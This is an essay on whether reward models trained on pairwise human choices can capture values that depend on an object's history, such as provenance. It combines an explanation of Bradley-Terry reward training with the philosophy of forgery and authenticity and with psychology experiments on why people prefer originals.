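# Can learned preference models capture values that depend on an object's history?

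## What is a history-dependent value, and what does a preference model learn?

A history-dependent value is one that a thing has partly because of its past, so two things with identical present features can differ in it. Suppose a master painted A, and someone else later made B, a duplicate that matches A in every observable present feature, down to the cracks in the varnish. A person who knows which is which prefers A. The paintings differ only in their provenance, meaning where each came from, who made it and whose hands it passed through. "Provenance" can also mean the written record of those facts, which can be wrong.

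A preference model, also called a reward model, is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of items and then scores any item, giving higher scores to what people prefer. Developers use these scores to shape how chatbots and other AI systems behave. The two paintings are a hard case for such a model because nothing on the canvas explains why people prefer A.

Examples also come from outside art. Matthes's *Engaging with the Past* lists the Parthenon, Gettysburg, the redwood forests and the tea ceremony among the things that people value for their historical significance, often simply for that reason, even if they are also beautiful or useful. Gettysburg is perhaps the clearest example, because much of the battlefield looks like any other Pennsylvania farmland.

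### The past as evidence, and the past for its own sake

People sometimes care about an object's past only as evidence of its present condition, which is not a case of history-dependent value. For example, an engineer may trust a bridge that has carried heavy traffic for eighty years over a new one of the same design, because the eighty years are evidence that the bridge is sound today. If she had a complete and reliable inspection of both bridges, she would learn nothing more from the old bridge's record.

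If s is an object's present state and h is its past, the engineer's value is a function v(s). She uses h only to estimate s, so h no longer matters once she knows s. A value is history-dependent if it is a function v(s, h) and, for some present state s and two different pasts h and h′, v(s, h) ≠ v(s, h′). The perfect duplicate is useful because it holds s fixed and changes only h.

A speculator complicates this. She prefers A because it will sell for more at auction, and her preference passes the duplicate test because buyers who know the provenance will pay less for B. But she values A's past only as a means to money, and A sells for more only because other people care about its past or expect others to.

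Fletcher (2009), in *Sentimental Value*, offers two tests for whether someone values an object for its history or only as a means to something else, such as comfort. He designed them for objects that people treasure because a loved one owned or gave them, but they apply more widely. The first test is whether the person would accept a replacement. If a woman keeps her dead father's watch only for the comfort it brings, she should gladly swap it for anything that comforts her slightly more, but people refuse such swaps. The second test is whether regret would be reasonable after a swap. Suppose the woman is offered so much comfort in exchange for the watch that she accepts. If she valued the watch only for comfort, she now has more of what she valued and has lost nothing, yet it seems reasonable for her to regret giving it up. Fletcher adds that people cherish some keepsakes that make them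 unhappier on balance, which is hard to explain if a keepsake is only a tool for feeling better.

Fletcher concedes that no argument here is likely to be conclusive. An opponent can always propose another purpose, such as honouring the dead, and Fletcher can only run the regret test again. Still, the tests are decent evidence of what people value, though weaker evidence of what they ought to value.

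### Final value and intrinsic value

Someone who prefers A for reasons other than money seems to value it for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Philosophers call this kind of value final value. An influential tradition holds that final value cannot depend on a thing's past. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore gave the classic statement of this view.

Moore's *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (1922) calls a kind of value intrinsic when whether a thing has it, and how much, depends solely on the thing's own intrinsic nature. The same thing therefore cannot have the value in some circumstances and lack it in others, and anything exactly like it must have the value to the same degree. Two separate things can be exactly alike, as two patches of colour can. So if A and B are exactly alike, they have the same intrinsic value, and the fact that the master painted A adds none. A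 perfect duplicate matches only in what anyone can observe, which is slightly less than Moore's exact likeness, but A's admirers don't value it for an undetectable difference in the pigment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) links this definition to Moore's earlier isolation test, which asks whether a thing would be good if it existed entirely alone. A painting that existed alone would have no painter, so this test also excludes any value that depends on who painted it.

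Moore thought that a value could be objective without being intrinsic. If "better" meant "favoured by evolution", he observed, then which of two types was better would be an objective question, but the answer would change with the environment. A's extra worth could be objective in the same way.

*Two distinctions in goodness* (Korsgaard 1996), a paper that dates from 1983, separates two ideas that the tradition treated as the same: being valuable for its own sake and being valuable because of its own nature. It contrasts final goods with instrumental goods, which people want as a means, and intrinsic goods with extrinsic goods, whose goodness has its source elsewhere. This allows a thing to be good for its own sake because of something outside it. Korsgaard's examples are a mink coat and beautifully enamelled frying pans, which people want partly for their own sakes but would not want at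 all if coats and pans had no use.

Shelly Kagan's example, the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, is the closest to the paintings. In a passage that Tucker quotes at length in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, Kagan suggests that the pen now has value as an end because of that use, even though the use is long over: "The world is richer for the existence of the pen". An identical pen from the same box would not have this value. Kagan (1998), in *Rethinking intrinsic value*, argues only that philosophers should leave this possibility open, and he keeps the word "intrinsic" for what Korsgaard calls "final" value.

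In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) go further and defend the possibility outright. Their examples include a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and an original work of art, which a person may value for its own sake precisely because it is not a copy. They also find an ambiguity in Korsgaard's term "source" of value. A thing's value might come from outside it because our desires confer the value, or because the value depends on the thing's relations to other things. Only the second kind of dependence is at issue with the paintings. If someone loves B purely for its colours, the value comes from the person but depends on nothing beyond the canvas. Similarly, knowing that a preference model's scores come from human choices does not settle which features of an object the scores depend on.

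A follower of Moore can reply that the real bearer of value is a state of affairs, such as "the painting that the master made exists". That state includes the link to the master, so its value is intrinsic. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the order of explanation, since the painting's existence, if good, is good because the painting is good. They also doubt that anyone can say whether the valuable state is the dress's existence, its continued existence, or the fact that nobody wilfully destroys it. This dispute matters little for a preference model, because on either account a description that omits the master omits something that the value depends on.

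Tucker raises a more fundamental objection, that the special value of these objects is not final because it derives from the value of something else. On Kagan's account, the pen has its special value because it was useful, and it was useful because of the good it helped bring about. "Because of" is transitive, so the pen's value derives from the value of that good. Similarly, Diana's dress would have a different value if she had been a villain, so its value must depend on the value of her life. Tucker concludes that these objects have sentimental value, which he treats as distinct from final value, although Fletcher had defined it as a kind of final value.

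Tucker's objection to the label "final" seems fair, but it doesn't challenge the dependence on the past, which the argument in fact relies on. *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (Langton, 2007) had already allowed for such cases. A man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage values it neither as a tool nor for its own sake, and a painting can have extrinsic but non-instrumental value "as the work of Picasso". History-dependent value is therefore the broader notion, and objects can have it even if Tucker is right that none of it is final. In practice, Tucker's villain example also means that valuing a dress correctly requires knowing something about its owner, not just who the owner was.

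### From choices to scores

A preference model learns from comparisons. A judge picks one of two items, and the dataset records the winner. The judge may be a paid annotator, an expert, another AI system or an automatic check (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). For a chatbot, the items are usually two answers to the same request. For the paintings, they might be two photographs or two catalogue entries. Developers collect comparisons because judging is much easier than producing. They also turn to preferences when there is no right answer, for instance on which of two poems is better (Lambert, *Lecture 8*).

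The model is a function r that takes an item x and returns a single number, r(x). To build one, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), engineers typically take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the part that predicts words and attach a layer that outputs one number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952, then ties these numbers to choices:

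P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge picks A. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the probability, which depends only on their difference.

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the judge's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is about 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If 80 of 100 judges pick A, and the model can score the two paintings separately, the best-fitting gap is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If all 100 pick A, the fit keeps improving as the gap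 grows, so no finite gap is best.

The gap measures how reliably people choose A, not how much more they value it. A weak preference shared by all the judges produces a larger gap than a strong one shared by 80% of them. The calculation also assumes that the model receives different inputs for A and B, which it may not if one is a perfect duplicate of the other.

A comparison also records which item won but not which quality decided it, a problem that *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes as causal ambiguity. If most winners in a dataset happen to be highly detailed, training may raise the weight on detail even where it is irrelevant. Suppose a judge picks A's catalogue entry because the master painted A, but the entry is also longer and mentions a famous museum. The recorded choice is equally consistent with a preference for the master's work, for longer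 entries, or for mentions of a famous museum.

The formula is also not an accurate theory of choice. It assumes that only score differences matter and that preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C), and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that real preferences violate both assumptions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raises a concern more relevant to provenance, which is that the model maps text on a screen to a number, while things outside the problem specification influence the judge's decision. For example, a judge comparing unlabelled photographs of two paintings might be influenced by knowing which one is the master's.

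Once trained, the model stands in for the judges. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual procedure for language models. Developers fit a reward model to pairwise choices from many crowdworkers, then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher scores. A simpler use is selection, in which a system produces several candidate outputs and keeps those with the highest scores. In both cases, factors that the score leaves out have no direct influence on the result.

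### Two senses of "history"

In reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by acting and receiving rewards, "history" means the sequence of observations and actions the agent has gone through so far, not an object's past. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and Lambert notes that this limits what such rewards can express. That limitation concerns the agent's memory, whereas a painting's past is a series of events in the world, most of which may have happened centuries before anyone built the agent.

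An agent's history includes an object's history only if the agent watched the object being made and has kept it in sight ever since. A robot that first sees painting A in a gallery has not observed A's past, even if it remembers every image its camera has ever recorded. Reading the wall label adds a statement about A's past to the robot's history, but the statement may be false. So a proof that some reward needs memory does not show that the reward can track provenance. A reward without memory can also depend on an object's origin if the latest observation includes a reliable record of it.

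The case of the two paintings then raises three separate questions:

1. Can a preference model represent a preference for A over B at all, given what it receives as input?

2. If it can, will data about people's choices teach it that preference, and not some other one that fits the same choices?

3. Does the preference deserve to be learned?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next. A model may be able to represent a value that its data never reveal. It may also learn a history-dependent preference perfectly when it would be better not to. For example, some buyers have refused a sound house because of the race of the family who lived there before, and that preference depends on the past just as a love of originals does.

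## Is a perfect forgery worth less than the original?

Philosophers of art have mostly debated originals and duplicates by discussing forgery. Their standard example is the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren. As Dutton recounts in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), critics in the years after the First World War refused to recognise van Meegeren's talent. He planned to forge a painting by Johannes Vermeer, the seventeenth-century master, let the critics praise it, and then reveal that he had painted it. He used badger-hair brushes so that no modern bristle would give him away, crushed his own lapis lazuli for pigment, studied old varnish recipes, collected old canvases and worked out how to crack the paint convincingly. The Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled the result, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, in 1937. Abraham Bredius, an authority on Dutch painting, called it "the masterpiece of Johannes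 Vermeer of Delft" and saw in it a depth of feeling he found in no other Vermeer.

The forgery made so much money that van Meegeren kept quiet and went on to paint more than a dozen fakes. Nobody caught him by looking at the pictures. One of them was found in the collection of the Nazi leader Hermann Göring, and van Meegeren confessed only after the Dutch authorities arrested him after the war for selling a national treasure to the enemy. Some critics still refused to believe him years later, though tests on the lead and radium in the pigment have since confirmed his story.

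The confession left the canvas in Rotterdam physically unchanged, but people no longer accepted it as a Vermeer. The effect on its price is easy to understand, but it is harder to say whether it became a worse painting. *Is a forgery worth less than an authentic work of art?* (Neil, 2014) discusses the critic Blake Gopnik, who thinks that forgery is clearly an economic crime but may not always be an aesthetic one.

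Unlike the case of paintings A and B, van Meegeren's has no original to compare with the forgery, because *Emmaus* was a new composition in Vermeer's manner. Hyde (2024), in *Forging Artistic Value*, distinguishes new works passed off under a false name from identical copies passed off as the original. *Emmaus* shows opinion changing while the object stays the same, but it doesn't show whether an original is worth more than its perfect duplicate.

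### The case for the copy

Philosophers who think a forgery can be as good as the original usually start from aesthetic empiricism, the view that a work's aesthetic value depends only on what people can perceive in it. In *Forgeries and art evaluation*, Kulka (2005) takes the clearest statement of this view from the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, who held that objects with all the same observable qualities "cannot differ in aesthetic value". Beardsley's argument applies directly to a perfect duplicate because, unlike Moore's, it requires only that nobody can observe a difference.

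Windsor's *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine* lists Clive Bell, Alfred Lessing and Jack Meiland as defenders of this tradition. Bell's *Art* (1913) argues that a picture's value lies in its "significant form", the arrangement of its lines and colours, which a viewer can appreciate without knowing where the picture came from. Bell accepted that an exact copy would be as moving as the original, but he thought actual copies fail to move people because they always differ slightly and viewers feel the difference.

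Meiland (1983) defended the same position for copies. Hyde cites him for the phrase "survival value", meaning the worth a piece has because of its age. A defender of copies can use a category like this to admit that the original has extra value but deny that this value is aesthetic. The writer Arthur Koestler was less generous, and thought that someone who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing but has no interest in a reproduction he could not tell from it is confused at best and a snob at worst.

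Peter Jaworski reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He holds that a work of art is an abstract entity that needs some physical vehicle but not any particular one, much as a novel needs some printed copy. If so, B contains the work just as fully as A does. He adds that even if originals and duplicates do differ in a way that affects their value, the duplicate could in principle be worth as much as the original or more.

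The empiricist's best evidence is the praise from 1937. Bredius and others admired what they saw, and everything they saw is still there. If they now withdraw the praise, it looks as if they were admiring Vermeer's name. But this argument assumes that they were judging only what was visible, which the other side rejects.

### What Lessing thought was missing

Lessing's *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) is unusual because it accepts the empiricist premise and still finds something wrong with *Emmaus*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

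1. Aesthetic value depends only on what a viewer can perceive in a work.

2. A viewer cannot perceive in a painting the fact that someone forged it.

3. So that fact cannot lower the painting's aesthetic value. In Lessing's words, "pure aesthetics cannot explain forgery".

4. Forgery is still an artistic fault, and people find it in creative arts such as painting but not in performing arts such as piano playing.

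5. So the fault must be a lack of something that belongs to creation, and this is originality.

According to *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007), Lessing uses "originality" to mean the novelty and achievement of an artist's or school's whole output, judged against its own period. A painting can be a separate object, as all paintings are, and even an original composition, as *Emmaus* was, without being original in this sense. Vermeer's style was new in the seventeenth century, but using it in 1937 added nothing to the history of art, however beautiful the picture. Lessing also says that a forgery lacks integrity because its style doesn't match its date.

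Irvin shows that this gap is neither necessary nor sufficient for forgery. If Georges Braque had signed Picasso's name to his own Cubist paintings to raise their price, they would have been forgeries with no gap at all. Artists such as Komar and Melamid openly work in the styles of earlier periods to comment on the history of art, and their works are not forgeries. Dutton adds that a lack of originality doesn't explain what is wrong with forgery either. If a pianist announces an improvisation but plays a piece he composed beforehand, the music is his own, but he has still deceived the audience about what he did.

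These objections weaken Lessing's diagnosis more than his premises. Lessing places originality, which depends on the past, outside aesthetic value, but he still counts it as part of what makes Vermeer a great artist. So even though he sides with the empiricists, his account allows A to have a kind of worth that B lacks. Kulka later made this division explicit, separating aesthetic value, which viewers assess by sight alone, from artistic value, which includes a work's place in the history of art. A preference model that learns from people's overall choices would have to capture both kinds of value.

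### Goodman and the difference that nobody can see yet

The best-known reply to empiricism is Nelson Goodman's, in *Languages of Art* (1968). He imagines a viewer looking at an original and a forgery. She knows from laboratory tests which is which, but she can't see any difference. Goodman thinks the pictures already differ aesthetically for her, and *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (Allesøe, 2018) quotes his three reasons. First, her knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference she can learn to see. Second, it makes her present looking a way to train herself to see that difference. Third, it changes what she should attend to now, and so changes her experience of the two pictures.

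Van Meegeren's career supports this. Goodman notes that an informed amateur can now easily tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer, though the experts of the 1930s could not. He argues that the experts had only one unfamiliar picture to compare with the accepted Vermeers. Once they accepted it, they used it as an example of what a Vermeer looked like, which made the next fake easier to accept. After van Meegeren confessed, scholars grouped the fakes separately, and the difference became easy to see. Dutton notes that the forgeries looked less like Vermeers as the series went on, and that it is hard to understand how anyone fell for some of the late ones.

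Irvin concludes from the same episode that an undetected forgery distorts people's judgment of many other works, because they train their eyes on false examples. Once people know the work is forged, it can sharpen their judgment by giving them something to compare the originals with.

Goodman's argument has much less force for a duplicate that stays indistinguishable forever. All three of his reasons concern learning to see a difference. If a viewer knew that nobody could ever see one, she would have nothing to train for and no reason to look at the two pictures differently. Goodman can reply that nobody is ever in a position to know this, which is a good reply for real paintings. The experts of 1937 would have been wrong to declare *Emmaus* indistinguishable from a Vermeer. But he still gives no reason to value A above B if someone did know.

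In effect, Goodman treats a painting's past as evidence about the features it has now. His view therefore gives a reason to track provenance, but not to think that a painting's value depends on its history. Nor does it favour the original. As Irvin points out, Goodman expressly denies arguing that forgeries are inferior. Sorting pictures correctly by author also seems like archival work, and Allesøe repeats an objection from Steele, who asks why the difference should count as aesthetic at all.

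### Works as achievements

Dutton gives a reason to value a forgery less even if nobody could ever learn to tell it from the original. He describes a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* and praises the pianist's dazzling speed. A friend then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same. Calling Smith a snob, as Koestler would, seems wrong, because Smith was admiring a feat that the pianist never performed.

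Dutton argues that every work of art is the end product of a performance in which someone solved problems with the materials and conventions available. For example, fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard colours to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyed it, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe completely. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colours but cannot see them as solutions. On this view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement, as do sped-up recordings and fake improvisations.

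On Dutton's account, the date, method and constraints of a work's making matter more than the artist's name. If scholars found that Shelley had written some decent stanzas attributed to Keats, Dutton thinks readers would hardly need to reassess the achievement. A's maker invented a composition, while B's maker matched a surface. Dutton holds that a forger's achievement is different in kind but not necessarily inferior, so his theory guarantees that A and B differ in what there is to admire, but not that A is the greater achievement. In most cases A presumably is, because the copyist took over solutions that the master had to find.

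Irvin objects that a greater achievement does not always make a better work. Suppose critics notice that two passages of a painting clash in style, then learn that this happened because the painter was losing her sight and had to work through a small magnifying glass, holding the rest of the canvas in memory. They may blame her less, but the clash is still a flaw and the picture is no better. Dutton's text offers a partial answer, since it ties achievement to what counts as success in a given kind of performance. Playing with ten fingers is part of what counts in piano playing, but good eyesight may not be part of what counts in painting. This handles the example but leaves the theory dependent on conventions that can change. Dutton accepts this, saying that if tempo engineering became normal, listeners would praise the engineers.

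Some attachments to originals have nothing to do with achievement. In 2009, people queued to see the original draft of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address at the Library of Congress, but no queue formed when the library displayed a facsimile that looked the same to the naked eye. Windsor takes this example from the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who says that people experience the genuineness of the object. Windsor objects that the facsimile is also genuine, since it is a genuine facsimile. He argues that visitors appreciate that Lincoln wrote on this paper for that occasion. A preference model given a field that records only "genuine: yes" would therefore lack the information people care about.

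### Davies and Currie on what the work is

If viewers admire what the artist did, one might go further and identify the artwork with that activity. In *Art as Performance* (2004), David Davies argues that the artwork is the particular performance in which the artist produced the canvas, and that the canvas is only the means of appreciating it. On this view, a perfect duplicate is not the master's work, because it comes from a different performance.

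In Stecker and Dilworth's *Dual Review* of the book (2005), Stecker argues that Davies's evidence does not require such a drastic conclusion. Davies points out that an artist's intentions can matter to appreciation even when she fails to carry them out, which is easy to explain if the work is the activity. Stecker replies that people judge a sports car and a family car by different aims, but they are still judging the cars. The same goes for Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon*, which most people would say hangs in a museum, something an activity cannot do. Stecker seems right, because a painting can be an object and still owe part of its value to how someone made it.

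Gregory Currie (1989), in *An Ontology of Art*, rejects empiricism as firmly as Davies does, but he also holds that a painting can have many instances with the same status as the "authentic" one. He identifies a work with a type of action, roughly arriving at a certain structure by a certain creative path, and holds that a sufficiently good copy gives access to that same work. Currie (1998), in *Works as physical objects*, predicts that if people often made such copies, originals would lose their "aura of indispensability". They might still fetch high prices, as the manuscripts of novels do, because of their personal and historical interest.

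So a work's history can matter to its value without making the original worth more than a copy. The preference for A also assumes that the relevant history belongs to the individual canvas. Currie may be right that this is false for artistic achievement. Anyone can use a perfect copy to study how Ghirlandaio dealt with the blue cloak, as long as they know whose solution it is. The assumption is far more plausible for the Gettysburg draft, because people care about the paper Lincoln handled.

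### Identical objects, different qualities

Kendall Walton's *Categories of Art* (1970) argues against empiricism by appealing to the same thing empiricists do, the qualities that viewers perceive. Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. These all have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but are moulded in relief, some with jagged peaks and others with rolling hills. People there would see Picasso's canvas as a perfectly flat guernica. They would take the shapes for granted and notice the flatness, so a picture that looks violent and dynamic to us might look cold or lifeless to them. Whether a work is dynamic therefore depends on the category in which one sees it. For Walton, the correct category depends partly on history, including what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised.

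A supporter of Kulka's division could try to separate what is visible in a work from the work's history by treating history as part of artistic value. Irvin thinks Walton's argument makes this separation hard to sustain, because qualities such as dynamism and serenity were supposed to be visible without reference to history. The objection seems sound, although it may not apply to simpler qualities, such as a pleasant contrast of two colours.

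Walton refutes the claim that appearance alone fixes aesthetic qualities, but he doesn't show that A and B must differ. His categories are ones that a viewer can recognise by looking, such as "painting" or "Cubist style", and "painted by Vermeer himself" is not one of them. A duplicate made to be seen as a Dutch interior could therefore belong to the same categories as the original, and it would then share the original's visible qualities.

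Mark Sagoff drew a stronger conclusion from a similar starting point. He argued that a painting is skilful only relative to a class of things, and that no legitimate class contains both Vermeers and forgeries of Vermeer. On his view, comparing their skill would be like comparing the skill of a portrait with that of a jailbreak. If Sagoff were right, a Bradley–Terry model would be wrong to score A and B on one aesthetic scale. But Irvin points out that critics make such comparisons all the time, and sensibly. They rank van Meegeren below Vermeer because the hands van Meegeren painted are flaccid and his light comes from inconsistent sources.

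Arthur Danto's *The Transfiguration of the Commonplace* (1981) opens with an imaginary exhibition of red squares that look the same but differ in identity. One shows the Red Sea after the Israelites have crossed and the Egyptians have drowned. Another is a Moscow landscape called "Red Square", and a third is a piece of minimalist geometry with the same title. There is also a canvas that the Renaissance painter Giorgione primed in red but never painted on, and a plain object with red paint on it, neither of which is a work of art. Dilworth writes in the review with Stecker that Danto thinks of an artwork as an object plus an interpretation. What a square is about, and whether it is art at all, depends on who made it and why.

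Danto argues convincingly that viewers cannot swap the interpretations between squares, because an interpretation must fit what the maker could have meant. Giorgione, for example, could not have been making a minimalist statement. One could still object that Danto has shown a difference in meaning and not in value. Irvin notes that many philosophers now accept that a work's value depends partly on the ideas it expresses, and these depend on context. But Danto's squares are independent works that happen to match, while B is a copy of A, and it is less clear that a copy expresses different ideas rather than repeating A's.

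### When the forgery has value of its own

Hyde argues that a perfect forgery can also gain value, whereas most of this debate is about whether it loses any. He keeps Kulka's division between aesthetic and artistic value and agrees that a perfect copy has all the aesthetic value of its original. He defines artistic value as a loose cluster of qualities that a society's museums and critics reward, including beauty, age, provenance, meaning and the power to reveal something new. A forgery lacks some of these but may have others, so it can have artistic value even without the original's provenance.

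Hyde singles out what he calls famous fakes. *Emmaus* now has a place in the history of art because it fooled so many people. Van Meegeren became a celebrity, the prices of his own works rose, and his son Jacques forged his father's work. Similarly, Rembrandt's copy of a painting by Pieter Lastman may be more valuable than the Lastman, partly because Rembrandt painted it.

Hyde's argument is weak where it treats the praise of 1937 as a sign that *Emmaus* had artistic merit whatever its origin. Bredius praised it as a Vermeer, and critics had shown little enthusiasm for van Meegeren under his own name. The point about famous fakes is better, but it supports history-dependent value, because *Emmaus* is valuable as a famous fake only because of what happened to it. A perfect duplicate made today would be worth less than van Meegeren's canvas because the duplicate fooled nobody in 1937. A model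 that learned only "original good, forgery bad" would therefore misjudge these cases. It would need to know what had happened to each object, including after it was made.

### Texts, scores and Pierre Menard

This doesn't apply to texts in the same way, since nobody thinks a correct paperback of *Ulysses* is a fake. Goodman called a work autographic if even an exact duplicate does not count as genuine, as with paintings, and allographic otherwise, as with novels and musical scores. *Appearance and History* (Terrone, 2018) quotes Flint Schier's examples of each. Whether a panel is Piero della Francesca's *Flagellation* depends on whether Piero had a hand in making it, while a book is *Ulysses* as long as it matches the original letter for letter. An autographic art form can still have many originals, as in printmaking, where every print from the artist's plate is genuine.

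Goodman explains the difference between books and paintings by notation. The alphabet determines which features of a page matter, so a reader can check one copy of *Ulysses* against another and ignore the typeface. Painting has no such notation, so any tiny difference between two canvases might matter, and the only way to be sure that a canvas has all the right features is to find out where it came from.

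The hard case is Jorge Luis Borges's short story "Pierre Menard, Author of the *Quixote*". Menard, a French Symbolist of the early twentieth century, sets out to arrive at the exact words of *Don Quixote* by his own efforts, without copying or updating the book, and he completes a few chapters. Borges's narrator finds Menard's text far richer than Cervantes's. The narrator reads Cervantes's description of history as the mother of truth as a conventional flourish, but takes the same words from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, as a startling claim that history creates truth. The narrator also finds Menard's style affected and archaic, whereas Cervantes wrote in the Spanish of his day.

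Goodman, in later work with Catherine Elgin, held that Menard had only produced another copy of Cervantes's text, which readers can interpret in more than one way. Danto and others think Menard wrote a different work. Jerrold Levinson, quoted on the blog Aesthetics for Birds, gives a general reason for this view. A sonnet is a sequence of words as a certain poet set it down at a certain time, so matching words are not enough to make two sonnets the same. Currie (2011), in *Art works, ontology of*, likewise says there are arguments for historical constraints on novels and musical works, though looser ones than Goodman saw in painting. The narrator is joking, but the point about style seems correct. If a text can be archaic in one work and ordinary in another, it is hard to see how these can be one work with one set of qualities.

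Critics have concluded that all art is autographic. Terrone disagrees, and separates a work's history from a copy's history. An object can show everything that matters for appreciating a work without coming from the work's author. A reader who owns Menard's chapters can therefore use them to read Cervantes's, as long as she has in mind the right facts about Cervantes, which are found in encyclopedias and shared memory rather than in the copy. Terrone argues that a lookalike of Piero's *Flagellation* can't replace the original in this way, because no set of facts would turn it into the panel that Piero painted.

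Peter Lamarque imagines two poets, White and Black, who independently write the same poem. A printer runs off identical sheets for both books, and a cleaner rescues a spare one from the bin and frames it. Lamarque thinks nothing about the sheet makes it White's poem or Black's, and that the reader decides whose it is. Spinella (2023), in *Literary Indiscernibles, Referential Forgery, and the Possibility of Allographic Art*, replies that the sheet might be neither. He imagines writing a novel that happens to match Paul Auster's *The New York Trilogy* word for word and giving it to a friend in a replica of the first edition's cover. The friend could fairly complain that this is not Auster's book. Readers would probably disagree about that, but the difference would matter only to a collector, since it has no bearing on reading Auster.

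A preference model that scores text, then, can usually ignore the history of a copy, but not the history of the work. Two files of the same poem deserve the same score, but if two poets wrote the same words two centuries apart, their poems may deserve different scores because only the first was original. The typical fraud is also plagiarism rather than forgery. Terrone cites Schier's remark that only autographic works can be forged and only allographic works can be plagiarised. A plagiarist presents good words under the wrong name.

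Text does have one practical advantage, which is that a statement about a work's origin is true of the work in every correct copy. Anyone can attach "written by Cervantes in 1605" to any correct copy of the first part of *Don Quixote*. But "painted by Vermeer" is true of only one canvas, so somebody has to know whether they have the original or a perfect duplicate before attaching it.

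## Do people prefer originals and human-made works?

Psychologists test whether people value an object differently when its present state is the same but they believe its past is different. To do this, they persuade people that a perfect duplicate exists, or describe one and ask what it is worth. The results also help identify which facts about the past people care about, and so what information a preference model would need.

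### The copying machine

Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom convinced children aged three to six that a machine could copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a replica, according to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*. A quarter of the children refused to let anyone copy the toy or blanket they slept with every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Hood and Bloom report that children more readily accepted an identical replacement for an ordinary favourite toy.

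The children may simply have doubted the machine. A small flaw in the copy, such as the wrong smell, would bother a child more if she slept with the toy. Hood and Bloom's other study is a better test of this explanation. They put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of precious metal or that it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought the copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they valued the Queen's goblet above any copy. Doubts about the machine should have lowered the value of both copies.

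Other experiments show that children of this age keep track of an individual object's past. Gelman and Echelbarger (2019), in *Children, Object Value, and Persuasion*, describe one with two identical Winnie-the-Pooh dolls. One was in the room while a child drew a picture, and the experimenter brought in the other afterwards. Four- and five-year-olds said that only the doll that had been there would know what the picture showed. Preschoolers, who presumably know very little about the art market, also call paint on a canvas a painting if someone put it there on purpose, but not if someone spilled it, even when the two look identical.

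### The creative act and the artist's hand

George Newman and Paul Bloom's *Art and authenticity* (2012) used five experiments to test two explanations for why adults value originals. People might value an original as the result of a unique creative performance, which is close to Dutton's view of art as achievement. Or they might believe in contagion, the idea that physical contact with a person leaves something of that person in an object.

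Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes an experiment on the creative act in which Newman and Bloom showed 180 people two unfamiliar paintings of the same covered bridge. Half heard that two artists had painted the scene by coincidence, and the other half heard that one artist had copied the other. The first group valued the paintings about equally. The second group gave the copy an especially low value and the original an especially high one. Both groups heard that only one of each painting existed, so scarcity doesn't explain the difference. Contagion doesn't explain it either, because each artist had touched his own canvas in both stories.

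Another experiment, with 256 people, tested whether a maker's physical contact with an object affects its value. Participants read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture, using either a very hands-on process or mostly machinery. People valued the hands-on sculpture much more highly, but the method made far less difference to the furniture. Contact with the artist also had a much larger effect when there was a single sculpture than when there were 100.

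A hands-on sculptor also does more of the work himself, so this experiment doesn't fully separate contact from achievement. The furniture results help somewhat to separate them, since a craftsman who works by hand also puts in more effort, and people gave him little credit for it. Newman and Bloom conclude that people have a special set of beliefs about art. The British artists' organisation a-n notes that people in Newman and Bloom's scenarios consistently valued duplicates below originals only when the artefacts were artworks.

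In 2014, Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith asked whether a duplicate can be the same work as the original. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes both of their studies. In one, 37 undergraduates read about a college student who made either an artwork or a tool. He or someone else then made an exact duplicate, and the original was destroyed. Participants were less likely to see the duplicate as a continuation of the original if it was an artwork than if it was a tool, but more likely if the artist, rather than someone else, had made the duplicate.

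In the larger study, 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn*. Mould damaged it, and the gallery had another artist duplicate it before the original was destroyed. The researchers varied three facts: whether the original artist had painted *Dawn* himself or had an assistant do it, whether the design was his own, and whether he considered it one of his finest works or a sell-out piece for a hotel lobby. Only the first had a strong effect. People were more likely to deny that the duplicate was *Dawn* if the artist had painted the original himself. One participant explained that "it wasn't touched by Frederick's hands".

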